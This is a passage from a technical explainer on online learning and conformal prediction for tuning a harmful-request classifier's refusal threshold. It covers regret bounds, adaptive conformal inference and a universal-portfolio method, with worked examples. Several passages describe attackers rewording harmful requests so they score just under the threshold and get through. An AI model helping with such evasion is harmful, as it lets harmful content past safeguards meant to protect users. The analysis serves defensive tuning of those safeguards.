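If the best of the 100 candidates has a total loss of 20, slightly better than the 24 in the earlier table, regret is at most about 18. The learner's expected loss is then at most 38, so it should miss no more than 38 of the 100 harmful requests, and fewer if wrongful refusals account for some of the loss. This guarantee is modest but meaningful. The appropriate η is now about 0.52, so a single miss removes 40% of a threshold's weight. Over a year of such days, with 36,500 harmful requests, the small-loss bound on regret is about 264, while the worst-case bound is about 29,000.

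The table shows how the one-day guarantee depends on the best threshold. Letting everything through costs 100.

| Best threshold's cost (*L*\*) | Regret at most | Learner's cost at most |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 11 | 16 |
| 20 | 18 | 38 |
| 70 | 30 | 100 |
| 91 | 34 | 125 |

For *L*\* to be 20, some fixed threshold must have done very well over the whole sequence, for instance with 15 misses and 5,000 wrongful refusals, which is possible only with a good classifier. If attackers reworded every harmful request as in the LlamaGuard tests described earlier, the cost at 0.5 would rise to about 91. Unless another threshold did much better, *L*\* would then be above about 70, and the bound would again not rule out the learner missing every harmful request.

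So the small-loss bound guarantees that the learner will find a nearly optimal threshold for its classifier. It doesn't show that the optimal threshold is good, which the operator has to establish by labelling traffic. The operator also needs a rough value of *L*\* in advance to set η. The standard remedy is to start from a low guess, then double it and restart whenever the evidence shows it is too low. This makes the bound somewhat larger, which matters more when the bound is 18 than when only the growth rate is of interest.

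### A sequence that defeats every continuous threshold

The best of 100 candidate thresholds may not be close to the best threshold of all. If most of the difficult requests score between 0.991 and 0.999, a grid with steps of 0.01 can't separate them. We could allow every threshold from 0 to 1, as Cover allowed every portfolio, but then it becomes a serious problem that each decision is all-or-nothing.

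A source could send its first request with a score of 0.5 and decide by a coin toss whether the request is harmful. If it is harmful, only thresholds of 0.5 or below classify it correctly, and the next score is 0.25. If it is harmless, only thresholds above 0.5 classify it correctly, and the next score is 0.75. The source continues this way, placing each new score at the midpoint of the range of thresholds that have made no errors.

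| Request | Score | Label | Thresholds with no errors so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | harmful | above 0, up to 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.25 | harmless | above 0.25, up to 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.375 | harmless | above 0.375, up to 0.5 |
| 4 | 0.4375 | harmful | above 0.375, up to 0.4375 |

Each label is an independent fair coin toss, so any learner will be wrong on half the requests on average. Yet a single threshold labels all of them correctly. If each error adds 1 to the loss, expected regret after *T* requests is therefore *T*/2, which is 1/2 per request however large *T* is. The source can toss all the coins in advance, so the requests and labels don't have to depend on the learner's choices.

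Blum and Kalai's proof for portfolios fails for thresholds because it relies on portfolios close to the best one earning nearly as much. After 20 requests of the bisecting sequence, the thresholds without errors occupy about a millionth of the range. Every other threshold refuses either all later requests or none of them, and so is wrong about half the time. Almost none of the initial wealth is therefore in good thresholds.

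The Littlestone dimension of a set of decision rules is the largest number of rounds for which a source can continue this way and, whatever labels the coins produce, still leave some rule in the set free of errors. Ben-David and colleagues show that these random labels force even a randomised learner to make at least half that many errors in expectation. The dimension is infinite for thresholds on a continuous scale, even though thresholds are among the easiest rules to learn when requests are independent draws from one distribution. The relevant measure in that setting is the VC dimension, the largest number of points that the rules can label in every possible way. For thresholds it is 1.

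A bisecting source can keep a learner's payoff low even when good thresholds aren't rare on any single round. Cohen-Addad and Kanade (2016), in *Online Optimization of Smoothed Piecewise Constant Functions*, construct one in which a fifth of the range earns the full payoff every round, yet the learner's expected payoff is at most half that of the best fixed point. This is possible because the source can choose exactly where the payoff jumps.

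### Finite precision

Real scores have finitely many digits, so bisection must eventually stop. With scores stored to nine decimal places, there are about a billion distinct thresholds, and a source can halve the range only about 30 times. Since the bounds depend on ln *N*, allowing a billion candidates raises them surprisingly little. With *L*\* at 20, the small-loss bound rises from 18 to about 50, so the learner's total loss is at most 70, which still rules out missing everything. The worst-case bound, which was already useless, roughly doubles to 3,200.

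This fully answers the claim that continuous thresholds are impossible to learn, but it is slightly unsatisfying because the guarantee now depends on how many decimal places the software keeps, a number unrelated to the traffic.

### Scores that do not cluster

Another reply is that nobody controls scores with the precision that bisection requires. In *Smoothed Analysis with Adaptive Adversaries*, Haghtalab, Roughgarden and Shetty (2021) let a hostile source choose each request's distribution but limit how concentrated it can be. A distribution is σ-smooth if no set of outcomes has more than 1/σ times its probability under the uniform distribution. With σ = 0.01, a band of scores 0.001 wide can receive at most 10% of the probability. By the 20th step of the bisecting sequence, such a source would have at most about a 1 in 10,000 chance of hitting the remaining range.

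Under this condition, Haghtalab and colleagues prove that regret for thresholds is of order √(*T* ln(*T*/σ)), up to further logarithmic factors. The result holds even if the source reacts to everything the learner has done so far. Real traffic is far from uniform because most harmless requests score close to 0, but a small σ increases the bound only slightly because σ appears only inside a logarithm. Repeated prompts are a more awkward problem. A classifier normally gives identical texts identical scores, so a prompt that thousands of people copy and paste puts positive probability on a single score, which violates the condition as stated.

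Dispersion is a more forgiving condition, because it concerns the scores that actually arrived. Balcan, Dick and Vitercik (2017), in *Dispersion for Data-Driven Algorithm Design, Online Learning, and Private Optimization*, call a sequence of cost functions (*w*, *k*)-dispersed if no ball of radius *w* contains jumps from more than *k* of them. The cost of a threshold on one request jumps only at that request's score. For thresholds, then, dispersion means that no band reaching *w* to either side of a point contains more than *k* scores. The regret bound is of order

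$$\sqrt{T \ln(1/w)} + k.$$

The proof returns to the argument about neighbouring thresholds. Thresholds within *w* of the best one differ from it on at most *k* requests and together hold roughly a fraction *w* of the initial wealth, so ln(1/*w*) replaces ln *N*. The condition only has to hold around the best threshold, so copied prompts elsewhere on the scale don't matter. An operator can check the condition afterwards from labelled logs. If the band around the best threshold contains 2,000 requests, three of them harmful, then moving within the band adds at most 5 to the loss in the running example.

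Whether attackers respect either condition is an empirical question. Cohen-Addad and Kanade defend smoothness because real problems are rarely truly adversarial, but they concede in a footnote that spammers may be an exception. People who reword a harmful request until it just gets through could produce many scores just below the current threshold. An operator might respond by adding a little random noise to each score, which smooths the distribution by construction. Balcan and colleagues similarly obtain dispersion for some problems purely from randomness inside the algorithm they are tuning. But the operator's regret is then measured against the best threshold for the noisy scores, which may perform worse than the best threshold for the original scores.

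The operator at least doesn't have to know how smooth the traffic is. Blanchard and Kpotufe (2025), in *Distributionally-Constrained Adversaries in Online Learning*, show that for thresholds, one algorithm makes average regret vanish whenever the family of distributions the source is restricted to allows it, without knowing that family. They also find that learning is possible for the same families whether the source is oblivious or adaptive, although the speed may differ.

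### Seeing a sample in advance

Livni and Singla (2026), in *Adversarial Online Classification with a Preview*, drop all restrictions on the scores and instead show the learner a random fraction *p* of the sequence before it starts. The source can put the requests in a hostile order, but it must fix the whole sequence before the preview, and the remaining requests arrive in that order. For thresholds, the best achievable excess loss is of order 1/*p* + √*T*. When *T* is a million requests, a preview of 1,000 is enough to make the first term as small as the second.

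The preview shows the learner where scores cluster, so it can place its candidate thresholds where they make a difference. It needs only the previewed requests' scores and positions in the sequence, not their labels, which helps when labelling is expensive. But the sample has to come from the whole sequence, including future requests. A platform working through a backlog of stored posts can draw such a sample, but a system that answers live requests can sample only past traffic, and the theorem does not cover that substitute if the traffic has since changed.

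## Does low regret keep the miss rate at its target?

Low regret alone does not keep the miss rate at its target, but low linearized regret, a stronger condition, does. An operator who would rather not say how many wrongful refusals are as bad as one miss can instead set a target miss rate α for the learner, such as 5% of harmful requests. Most of the theory comes from conformal prediction, a family of methods that attach to each prediction a set of answers meant to include the true one in a chosen share of cases. A true answer outside the set corresponds to a miss.

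### Pinball loss

The formulas are simpler in terms of strictness, *b* = 1 − threshold. At *b* = 1 the system refuses everything, and at *b* = 0 it refuses only requests with a risk score of exactly 1. A round is now one harmful request, which reviewers label after the system has decided, and $S_t$ is 1 minus its risk score. The system misses the request if $S_t$ is above the strictness $b_t$ and catches it otherwise. Harmless requests do not affect the learning.

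The pinball loss of strictness *b* on request *t* is

$$\ell_t(b) = \max\{(1-\alpha)(S_t - b),\ \alpha(b - S_t)\}.$$

It is zero when *b* equals $S_t$ and rises in a straight line on either side, steeply for a miss and gently for a catch. With a target of 5%, the slope is −0.95 after a miss and +0.05 after a catch. If $m_t$ is 1 for a miss and 0 for a catch, the slope at the learner's choice is

$$g_t = \alpha - m_t.$$

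The average slope over *T* requests is therefore α minus the miss rate, so the miss rate is on target exactly when the slopes sum to zero. For a fixed *b*, this happens when there are 19 catches for every miss. The total loss is also lowest at that point, so the best fixed threshold in hindsight misses 5% of the harmful requests, or as close to 5% as tied scores allow.

Pinball loss also avoids the problem that all-or-nothing decisions caused, because moving *b* by 0.01 changes the loss on any request by less than 0.01. Thresholds close to the best one therefore do nearly as well, and a source can't force high regret by bisecting the scale. But the miss rate depends only on which side of the threshold a score fell, while pinball loss measures how far away it was.

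### Low regret with the wrong miss rate

Liu and colleagues show that low regret need not keep the miss rate at its target, using an example based on one in *Gradient Equilibrium in Online Learning* (Angelopoulos, Jordan and Tibshirani, 2025). Every harmful request has the same value *S*, and the learner plays $b_t = S + 1/\sqrt{t}$. The best fixed choice, *b* = *S*, has no loss, and the learner's loss in round *t* is α/√*t*. Regret after *T* rounds is therefore at most 2α√*T*, which grows more slowly than *T*. But the learner catches every request, so its miss rate stays at 0 instead of approaching the target α.

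The same construction can also produce too many misses. If the learner sets its threshold at $S + 1/\sqrt{t}$, it misses every harmful request, yet its regret is at most $2(1-\alpha)\sqrt{T}$. For example, if every harmful request scores 0.5, the threshold after 10,000 requests has fallen to 0.51, which is still too high to refuse any of them.

Regret can even be negative while the learner misses every harmful request. *The Relationship between No-Regret Learning and Online Conformal Prediction* (Ramalingam, Kiyani and Roth, 2025) gives an example with a 50% target, which the third row below adapts to 5%. Harmful requests alternate between scores of 0.5 and 0, and the learner's threshold is always 0.01 too high, so its loss is 0.0095 per request. The best fixed threshold is 0, which catches everything but is far too strict for every other request, so its average loss is higher, at 0.0125.

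| Scores of harmful requests | Learner's threshold | Average regret | Miss rate (target 5%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0.5 | Rises towards 0.5 | Tends to 0 | 0% |
| Always 0.5 | Falls towards 0.5 | Tends to 0 | 100% |
| 0.5 and 0 in turn | 0.51 and 0.01 in turn | −0.003 | 100% |
| Always 0.5 | 0 for 19 requests, then 1 for one | 0.0475 | 5% |

The last row shows the converse, a perfect miss rate with high regret. Angelopoulos and colleagues say that a sequence of choices is in gradient equilibrium when the average slope of the loss along it tends to zero. For pinball loss, this means that the miss rate tends to α. They show that neither gradient equilibrium nor low regret implies the other. They prove a similar result for squared error, which is smooth, so the kink in the pinball loss is not the only cause. An operator who wants both properties therefore needs a guarantee for each, or a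 single stronger guarantee that implies both.

### When ordinary regret is enough

Ordinary regret controls the miss rate if harmful requests are independent draws from one distribution and the learner sees nothing about a request before setting the threshold. Ramalingam and colleagues prove this for distributions in which scores are neither too bunched nor too sparse. The learner can't match its threshold to a score it can't predict, so it can keep its loss low only by staying close to the right quantile, the value of *b* that misses a share α of requests. The extra expected loss grows with the square of the distance from that quantile, so regret of order √*T* gives a miss-rate error of order $T^{-1/4}$, and halving the error takes 16 times as many requests.

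The result fails if the threshold can depend on a feature of the request, even if requests are still drawn independently. Suppose harmful requests arrive at random in two languages, and the classifier always gives a score of 0.5 to those in the first language and 0 to those in the second. A system that uses a threshold of 0.51 for the first language and 0.01 for the second reproduces the third row of the table.

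Ramalingam and colleagues find that adversarial sequences require a different condition, low swap regret. Swap regret groups the rounds by the threshold the learner used and measures how much loss a single replacement threshold would have saved in each group. In the third row, replacing 0.51 with 0.5 and 0.01 with 0 would remove the entire loss, so swap regret is high even though ordinary regret is negative. If the scores within each group are spread out enough, low swap regret is equivalent to a miss rate near α in each group. This is more than the operator asked for, since a miss rate of α in every group implies a miss rate of α overall.

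Another option is to design the loss so that low ordinary regret is enough to limit the miss rate. *Online Conformal Prediction with Adversarial Semi-bandit Feedback via Regret Minimization* (2026) uses a loss that combines misses with prediction set size. Any learner with sublinear regret on that loss has a long-run miss rate of at most about α, though it may be lower.

### Correcting the threshold after every request

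The best-known method for hitting a target miss rate doesn't rely on regret at all. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, proposed making the system stricter after each miss and slightly more lenient after each catch. Their original version adjusts the level at which it reads a quantile from recent scores. Applied directly to strictness, the rule is

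$$b_{t+1} = b_t + \gamma (m_t - \alpha),$$

where γ is a fixed step size. With a 5% target and γ = 0.02, a miss lowers the threshold by 0.019 and a catch raises it by 0.001, so 19 catches undo one miss. This is gradient descent on pinball loss, since each step moves *b* against the slope.

Adding up the updates makes all the intermediate values of *b* cancel, which mathematicians call a telescoping sum. If $M_T$ is the number of misses in *T* requests,

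$$M_T - \alpha T = \frac{b_{T+1} - b_1}{\gamma}.$$

The number of misses can therefore be far from its target only if *b* has moved a long way, and it can't. Once *b* reaches 1 the system catches everything, so *b* falls. If *b* drops below 0 the system misses everything, so *b* rises. Starting between 0 and 1, it stays within a range of length 1 + γ, and so

$$\left|\frac{M_T}{T} - \alpha\right| \le \frac{1+\gamma}{\gamma T}.$$

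With γ = 0.02, the number of misses is never more than 51 away from its target. The running example has 36,500 harmful requests in a year, so the system would miss between 1,774 and 1,876 of them, whatever the traffic and even if attackers adapt to the threshold. The same limit holds for any unbroken stretch of requests. The limit is of little use over one day, when the target is 5 misses in 100 harmful requests and the limit allows up to 56.

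Gibbs and Candès tested their adaptive version on volatility forecasts for 12 stocks, and it did well on all of them. On Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis, it stayed close to its target while the fixed version failed. They plotted only four of the stocks, chosen because the fixed version had clearly failed on them.

The adaptive rule keeps the number of misses closer to its target than chance would. Suppose the traffic never changes and a fixed threshold misses each harmful request with a probability of 5%. Over a million such requests, luck would typically put the total about 218 misses above or below 50,000. The adaptive rule's total is never off by more than 51, so the rule has to compensate for luck. The drawback is that it becomes more lenient after a run of catches, even though the traffic hasn't changed.

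Gui, Barber and Ma (2026) show in *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage* that some of this instability is unavoidable. If the permitted error in the miss rate shrinks no faster than 1/√*T*, an algorithm can stay within that limit on every sequence and still be about as accurate as ordinary calibration on independent, identically distributed data. A limit that shrinks faster forces larger departures from the ideal threshold. Their method estimates the threshold from past scores in the usual way and overrides it only when the running total of misses would otherwise break the limit.

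### Limits on the threshold

Operators may want to restrict how far an automatic rule can move the threshold. A floor on strictness, *b* ≥ *f*, stops the system from becoming too lenient. The update becomes

$$b_{t+1} = \max\{f,\ b_t + \gamma(m_t - \alpha)\}.$$

The floor can only raise *b*, so each step satisfies $\gamma(m_t - \alpha) \le b_{t+1} - b_t$. Adding these up gives

$$M_T \le \alpha T + \frac{b_{T+1} - b_1}{\gamma} \le \alpha T + \frac{1 + \gamma - f}{\gamma}.$$

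Capping the threshold tightens the upper bound on misses. If the threshold may never go above 0.5, so that *f* = 0.5, the system has at most 26 misses more than its target instead of 51. But the cap removes the lower bound, so the system may miss far fewer harmful requests than the target allows and refuse more harmless ones as a result.

Capping strictness at *b* ≤ *c* limits wrongful refusals, but it can break the guarantee, which holds for any traffic only because the system can always refuse everything. The cap can only lower *b*, which reverses the inequality and leaves only a lower bound on misses. Suppose the threshold may never go below 0.2, and attackers find wordings that score 0.1. The system then misses every such request, however many arrive. Without the cap, the rule would keep lowering the threshold until it caught them, which might mean refusing most harmless traffic too.

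How an engineer implements the floor on *b* also affects how quickly the threshold responds to new misses. Suppose the program applies the floor only when it makes a decision, so the running value of *b* can drift below it. With γ = 0.02 and a 5% target, 10,000 harmful requests in a row that are easy to catch at the floor lower the running value by 10. If attackers then find a wording that gets through, the system will miss it more than 500 times before the threshold moves. The total number of misses still stays within the long-run bound, because the earlier catches offset the later misses. If the program instead applies the floor to the running value itself, the first miss lowers the threshold immediately, and the bound of 26 excess misses holds over any stretch of requests.

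*A Black-Box Reduction from Regret to Multi-Level Coverage* (Liu, Dobriban and Orabona, 2026) proves that a limit applied only at the moment of decision preserves the full guarantee if it satisfies a condition called inward flow, under which an update starting at the edge of the permitted range never points outside it. The paper mainly uses this result to keep several thresholds with different targets in the right order. A useful floor fails the condition whenever the system catches a harmful request at the floor, because the next update would point downwards. A cap fails it whenever the system misses a harmful request at the cap, because the next update would point upwards.

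### Why linearized regret is enough

The telescoping argument works because of the particular form of the update. Linearized regret gives a guarantee for any algorithm, including universal portfolios. It replaces each loss with its tangent line at the learner's choice, so that compared with a fixed strictness *u* it is

$$\text{LinRegret}_T(u) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} g_t (b_t - u).$$

A convex function never falls below its tangent, so linearized regret is at least as large as ordinary regret. In the counterexample with $b_t = S + 1/\sqrt{t}$, the pinball loss has slope α at every $b_t$. The loss starts rising again below *S*, but the tangent lines continue downwards. The learner's linearized regret against *u* = *S* − 0.1 is therefore at least 0.1α*T*, which isn't low because it grows in proportion to *T*.

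Liu and colleagues prove that an algorithm with low enough linearized regret must hit its target. Suppose linearized regret is at most *F*(|*u*|) for every real number *u*. Rearranging the definition gives

$$u \sum_{t=1}^{T} (-g_t) \le F(|u|) + \sum_{t=1}^{T} (-g_t b_t).$$

Each term in the last sum is at most 1 − α. After a miss, it equals $(1-\alpha)b_t$, and $b_t$ is below $S_t$, which is at most 1. After a catch, it equals $-\alpha b_t$, which is never positive because $b_t$ is at least $S_t$. The sum on the left is $M_T - \alpha T$. Setting *u* to *r* if there were too many misses and to −*r* if there were too few, then dividing by *rT*, gives

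$$\left|\frac{M_T}{T} - \alpha\right| \le \frac{F(r)}{rT} + \frac{1-\alpha}{r}.$$

This holds for every positive *r*. The second term shrinks only if *r* grows, so the error tends to zero if *r* can increase with *T* while *F*(*r*)/(*rT*) vanishes.

The proof therefore compares the learner with values of *b* far outside the usable range from 0 to 1. For gradient descent starting at *b* = 0, a standard bound is *F*(*r*) = *r*²/(2γ) + γ*T*/2. With γ = 0.02, a 5% target and 36,500 harmful requests, the best choice of *r* is about 37, which gives thresholds of −36 and 38. No operator would use these thresholds, and −36 makes the same decisions as 0, but they matter in the proof because tangent lines, unlike decisions, keep changing outside the range.

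Low regret against only the usable thresholds, those from 0 to 1, doesn't ensure that the miss rate stays at its target. Suppose the classifier gives every harmful request a score of 0, and the learner's threshold in round *t* is 1/√*t*. The learner misses every request, yet its linearized regret against any threshold from 0 to 1 is at most 2(1 − α)√*T*. The failure shows up only in its regret against negative thresholds. An operator who runs Hedge on pinball loss with 100 candidate thresholds between 0 and 1 therefore can't use this theorem to bound the miss rate, because *r* can't exceed 1, so the second term alone is at least 0.95.

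The general result is also weaker than the direct argument when both apply. For the gradient descent example, it bounds the error after a year at 5.1 percentage points, which is more than the 5% target, whereas the telescoping sum bounds it at 0.14 points. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their general lemma is not sharp for gradient descent and recover the better bound by tracking *b* directly.

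### Meeting the target without telling requests apart

A system can meet its target miss rate on average and still be useless. Suppose the target is 1%, and a system refuses every request until it has caught 99 harmful ones, then allows every request until it has missed one, and repeats. Its miss rate is exactly 1% after every hundredth harmful request, though it never uses the classifier. In the running example, it would also refuse about 990,000 harmless requests a day. Liu and colleagues include a predictor of this kind in their paper and call coverage alone "a meaningless metric".

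Adaptive conformal inference does much the same if the step is too large. With γ = 20 and a 5% target, a miss at *b* = 0 raises *b* to 19. The system then refuses everything for the next 19 harmful requests, each of which lowers *b* by 1. Once *b* is back at 0, the system misses the next harmful request unless it scores exactly 1. Even so, the formal bound guarantees that the number of misses stays within about one of the target, and the bound tightens as the step grows.

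Also requiring low regret rules out such schedules on traffic where a fixed threshold works well. Bhatnagar, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Improved Online Conformal Prediction via Strongly Adaptive Online Learning*, make this argument against rules that ignore the data. In the last row of the earlier table, the schedule's average regret stays at 0.0475 per request. Gradient descent with γ = 0.02 can't behave like that schedule, because its average regret eventually falls to about 0.0005 or less. This is the practical reason to use linearized regret, which bounds both ordinary regret and the miss rate.

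The miss rate can still be far from its average at a particular time. *Optimal training-conditional regret for online conformal prediction* (2026) criticises long-run coverage in general for ensuring neither reliable coverage at a given time nor informative predictions. If each day brought the same number of harmful requests, a system could miss none for 95 days and all of them for the next five, and still average 5%. At 100 harmful requests a day, the adaptive rule with γ = 0.02 would prevent this because it allows at most 76 misses in any 500 harmful requests, but it could still miss 50 in a row.

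### Separate targets and subgroups

An operator might want to miss at most 5% of harmful requests and wrongly refuse at most 0.4% of harmless ones. In the running example, a threshold of 0.2 meets the first target with 4% wrongful refusals, and a threshold of 0.5 meets the second with 20% misses. No single threshold meets both targets, because raising it increases misses and lowering it increases wrongful refusals. A learner tuned to a 5% miss rate will settle near 0.2, however many harmless requests are refused there. If attackers reword their requests to score lower, the learner has to lower the threshold to keep misses at 5%, which increases wrongful refusals further.

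Two thresholds can each track their own target, the first using labelled harmful requests and the second using labelled harmless ones. The first would settle near 0.2 and the second near 0.5. The system could then allow requests that score below 0.2 and refuse those that score 0.5 or more. Requests in between would need something else, such as human review or a better classifier, because allowing them all would let through too many harmful requests and refusing them all would block too many harmless ones.

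Meeting a miss-rate target across all harmful requests also doesn't guarantee meeting it for any particular kind. If 90% of harmful requests are in English and the system catches all of those, it can miss half of the rest and still have a 5% miss rate overall. When groups don't overlap and the system can tell which group a request belongs to before deciding, the operator can run a separate update for each group, which gives each its own bound. With γ = 0.02, a group needs 5,100 labelled harmful requests before the bound guarantees a miss rate within one percentage point of the target.

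Groups that can overlap, such as a language and a type of account, need a joint method. Ramalingam and colleagues give each group an adjustable term and set *b* to the sum of the terms for the request's groups. After each labelled request, the rule updates only those terms. They prove that the miss-rate error in a group with $T_i$ of the *T* requests is at most of order √*T*/$T_i$. The bound for a group that supplies 1% of the harmful requests is therefore 100 times as large as the bound for a group that includes them all. In their experiments, the terms stayed much smaller than the proof allows. They conjecture that a better bound holds when each request is either fully in a group or fully outside it, but could not prove it.

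## How can a universal portfolio set a threshold?

A universal portfolio can set a threshold by betting on misses. Liu and colleagues build an artificial market with two assets, one that gains value after a miss and one that gains value after a catch. They run Cover's algorithm in this market and use the size of its bet as the next threshold. Their method, UP-OCP (universal portfolio online conformal prediction), has low linearized regret, so its miss rate approaches the target and its average regret tends to zero. It also has no step size to tune.

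Liu and colleagues designed UP-OCP for forecasting, where *b* is the half-width of an interval around a predicted value, *S_t* is the size of the forecast error, and a miss occurs when the true value falls outside the interval. The proofs only compare *b_t* with a non-negative number *S_t*, so they also apply to refusals, with *b* as strictness and *S_t* as 1 minus the risk score of the *t*-th harmful request. None of their experiments test this adaptation, which also requires reviewers to identify every harmful request, including those the system let through.

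### A market in misses and catches

After a miss, the first asset multiplies the money in it by 1/α and the second becomes worthless. After a catch, the first becomes worthless and the second multiplies its money by 1/(1 − α). With a target miss rate of 5%, these multipliers are 20 and about 1.053. An investor who starts every round with 5% of their money in the first asset and the rest in the second neither gains nor loses money, since 0.05 × 20 and 0.95 × (1/0.95) both equal 1. Any other fixed split can increase the investor's wealth over time only if the miss rate differs from 5%.

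The universal portfolio doesn't know the miss rate in advance, so it averages over all fixed splits. With the Beta(½,½) prior, the integrals in Cover's formula reduce to a fraction. If the system has missed *N* of the first *t* − 1 harmful requests, the share of wealth in the first asset is

$$\lambda_t = \frac{N + \tfrac12}{t}.$$

This is the miss rate so far, calculated as if the record had begun with half a miss and half a catch. Computing the integrals numerically would take a total number of steps that grows like *t*², whereas this version needs only a few operations per request. The strictness is then

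$$b_t = W_{t-1}\,\frac{\lambda_t - \alpha}{\alpha(1-\alpha)},$$

where *W* is the portfolio's wealth, which starts at 1. After a miss, the program multiplies its wealth by λ_t/α. After a catch, it multiplies its wealth by (1 − λ_t)/(1 − α).

Wealth rises by (1 − α)*b_t* after a miss and falls by α*b_t* after a catch, so *b_t* is the stake in a bet that the system will miss the next harmful request. Unlike a gambler's stake, this one affects the result, because a larger *b* makes the system stricter and a miss less likely. A series of misses increases the portfolio's wealth, which raises its stakes until the misses stop.

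### Eight requests by hand

Suppose the target is 5% and every harmful request has a risk score of 0.8, so that *S* = 0.2.

| Harmful request | Share λ | Strictness *b* | Threshold (1 − *b*) | Result | Wealth afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 9.47 | below 0 | catch | 0.526 |
| 2 | 0.250 | 2.22 | below 0 | catch | 0.416 |
| 3 | 0.167 | 1.02 | below 0 | catch | 0.364 |
| 4 | 0.125 | 0.58 | 0.42 | catch | 0.336 |
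| 5 | 0.100 | 0.35 | 0.65 | catch | 0.318 |
| 6 | 0.083 | 0.22 | 0.78 | catch | 0.307 |
| 7 | 0.071 | 0.14 | 0.86 | miss | 0.438 |
| 8 | 0.188 | 1.27 | below 0 | catch | 0.375 |

The system refuses every request when *b* is 1 or more. With one harmful request in 10,000, as in the running example, it refuses about the first 30,000 requests. It then works normally for a while, but after its first miss it refuses everything again for about 10,000 requests. If reviewers report only in the evening, *b* stays at its opening value of 9.47 all day, and the system refuses all of the first day's million requests.

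Later misses have less effect. If the sequence continues, the second miss, at request 16, raises *b* to 0.78, and the third, at request 26, raises it to 0.61. Stricter targets make the problem worse because the formula divides by α. With a 1% target and the same scores, the system refuses everything until it has caught eight harmful requests, which takes nearly two hours in the running example. When it misses request 22, *b* jumps to 1.92 and stays above 1 for the next seven harmful requests.

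This is much less of a problem in forecasting. Stock price errors can be in the tens, so an interval with a half-width of 9.47 may be ordinary. Risk scores cannot exceed 1, and the formula does not include that limit.

One possible remedy is to start with less wealth, since *b* is proportional to it. Liu and colleagues fix the starting wealth at 1, but the related betting algorithm in Orabona's textbook leaves it as an input. *Parameter-Free and Group Conditional Online Conformal Prediction* (Bharti, Pal and colleagues, 2026) runs one portfolio for each of *k* groups and starts each with 1/*k*, which adds only ln *k* to the main term in its bound. Starting at 0.1 would also loosen the theoretical bound only slightly, raising the permitted miss rate for a 1% target from about 1.68% to 1.74% after 10,000 harmful requests.

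But in the example with a 5% target, it only postpones the shutdown. The opening strictness is now 0.95, and the system misses requests 3 and 7. The second miss raises *b* to 1.26, so the service still shuts down. Another remedy is to run the rule on old labelled requests before launch, so that the largest swings happen offline. The guarantee then covers the old and new requests together, so misses before launch count towards the total.

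### Why the miss rate has to approach its target

The proof compares a ceiling on the portfolio's wealth with a floor.

Wealth has a ceiling because the size of each win is limited. A positive stake wins only after a miss, which happens only if *b_t* is below *S_t*. Since *S_t* is at most 1, each win adds at most 1 − α, so wealth after *T* harmful requests is at most 1 + (1 − α)*T*.

For the floor, suppose the system has missed a share *p* of the harmful requests. The best fixed split in hindsight puts exactly that share in the first asset, and its wealth is

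$$S_T^* = e^{\,T\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,\alpha)}, \qquad \mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,\alpha) = p\ln\frac{p}{\alpha} + (1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-\alpha}.$$

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far *p* is from α and is zero only when they are equal. If the miss rate stays away from its target, the benchmark's wealth grows exponentially. By Cover and Ordentlich's theorem, the universal portfolio ends with at least the benchmark's wealth divided by √(π(*T* + 1)).

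For example, suppose a system with a 1% target had missed 30 of 1,000 harmful requests. The best fixed split would have multiplied its money by about 520,000, so the universal portfolio would have multiplied its money by at least 520,000/56, or about 9,300. But the ceiling is 991, so 30 misses are impossible. The same calculation rules out 28 misses but not 27.

Liu and colleagues turn this into an explicit bound. For scores between 0 and 1, let

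$$\varepsilon_T = \frac{1}{T}\left[\ln\big(1+(1-\alpha)(T+1)\big) + \tfrac12\ln\big(\pi(T+1)\big)\right].$$

Then the miss rate satisfies

$$\left|\frac{M_T}{T}-\alpha\right| \le \varepsilon_T + \sqrt{2\alpha(1-\alpha)\,\varepsilon_T}.$$

The linearized regret against any fixed strictness *u* grows no faster than √(α(1 − α)*T* ln *T*) plus a term of order ln *T*. Ordinary regret is no larger than linearized regret, so the same bound covers it.

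### What the bound allows at a 1% target

The table gives the largest miss rate that each bound permits. The fourth column uses the KL inequality without the simplification that produced the explicit formula. The last column applies the telescoping bound from the previous section to gradient descent with a fixed step of 0.02.

| Labelled harmful requests | Traffic in the running example | UP-OCP, explicit bound | UP-OCP, KL inequality | Fixed step of 0.02 |
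|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 million (1 day) | 12.3% | 6.8% | 52% |
| 1,000 | 10 million (10 days) | 3.6% | 2.8% | 6.1% |
| 10,000 | 100 million (100 days) | 1.7% | 1.6% | 1.5% |

After one day, the explicit bound allows 12 misses in 100 harmful requests, although a fixed threshold of 0.2 would miss only 5. After 100 days, it allows 167 misses, compared with a target of 100. To guarantee a miss rate of at most 1.1%, the operator would need roughly 440,000 labelled harmful requests, which would take about 12 years to collect at 100 a day.

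UP-OCP's bound on the miss-rate error is much tighter than the fixed step's at first, but by 10,000 harmful requests the fixed step's is slightly tighter. The fixed step's advantage then grows, because its bound shrinks like 1/*T* and UP-OCP's like √(ln *T*/*T*). In their later work on multiple targets, Liu and colleagues point out a drawback of the faster rate. With a fixed step, the regret bound grows in proportion to *T*, so average regret may level off above zero. Shrinking the step like 1/√*T* prevents that, but the miss-rate error then also shrinks only like 1/√*T*.

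Not having to choose a step size is most useful when the size of the errors is unknown. Liu and colleagues prove their bound for forecast errors that can grow as fast as any power of *t*, and show that Apple's share price produced errors with a roughly quadratic trend. An operator setting a refusal threshold has an easier problem because risk scores always lie between 0 and 1, so a step of 0.02 is a reasonable choice before any traffic arrives. The case for UP-OCP is therefore weaker for refusals than for share prices.

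### Errors fall on the side of too many misses

The bound above is two-sided, but the update rule makes it almost impossible for UP-OCP to have too few misses. If the miss rate so far drops far enough for λ_t to fall below α, the formula gives a negative *b*, so the system is certain to miss the next harmful request. Apart from ties at a risk score of exactly 1, the total number of misses therefore never falls more than half a miss below the target.

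The overall miss rate can stay well above the target for a long time, even on perfectly steady traffic. In the example where every harmful request scores 0.8 and the target is 5%, the rule misses 68 of the first 1,000. Keeping *b* near 0.2 requires a positive stake, and the stake is positive only while the recorded miss rate exceeds the target. The excess shrinks slowly as the record grows.

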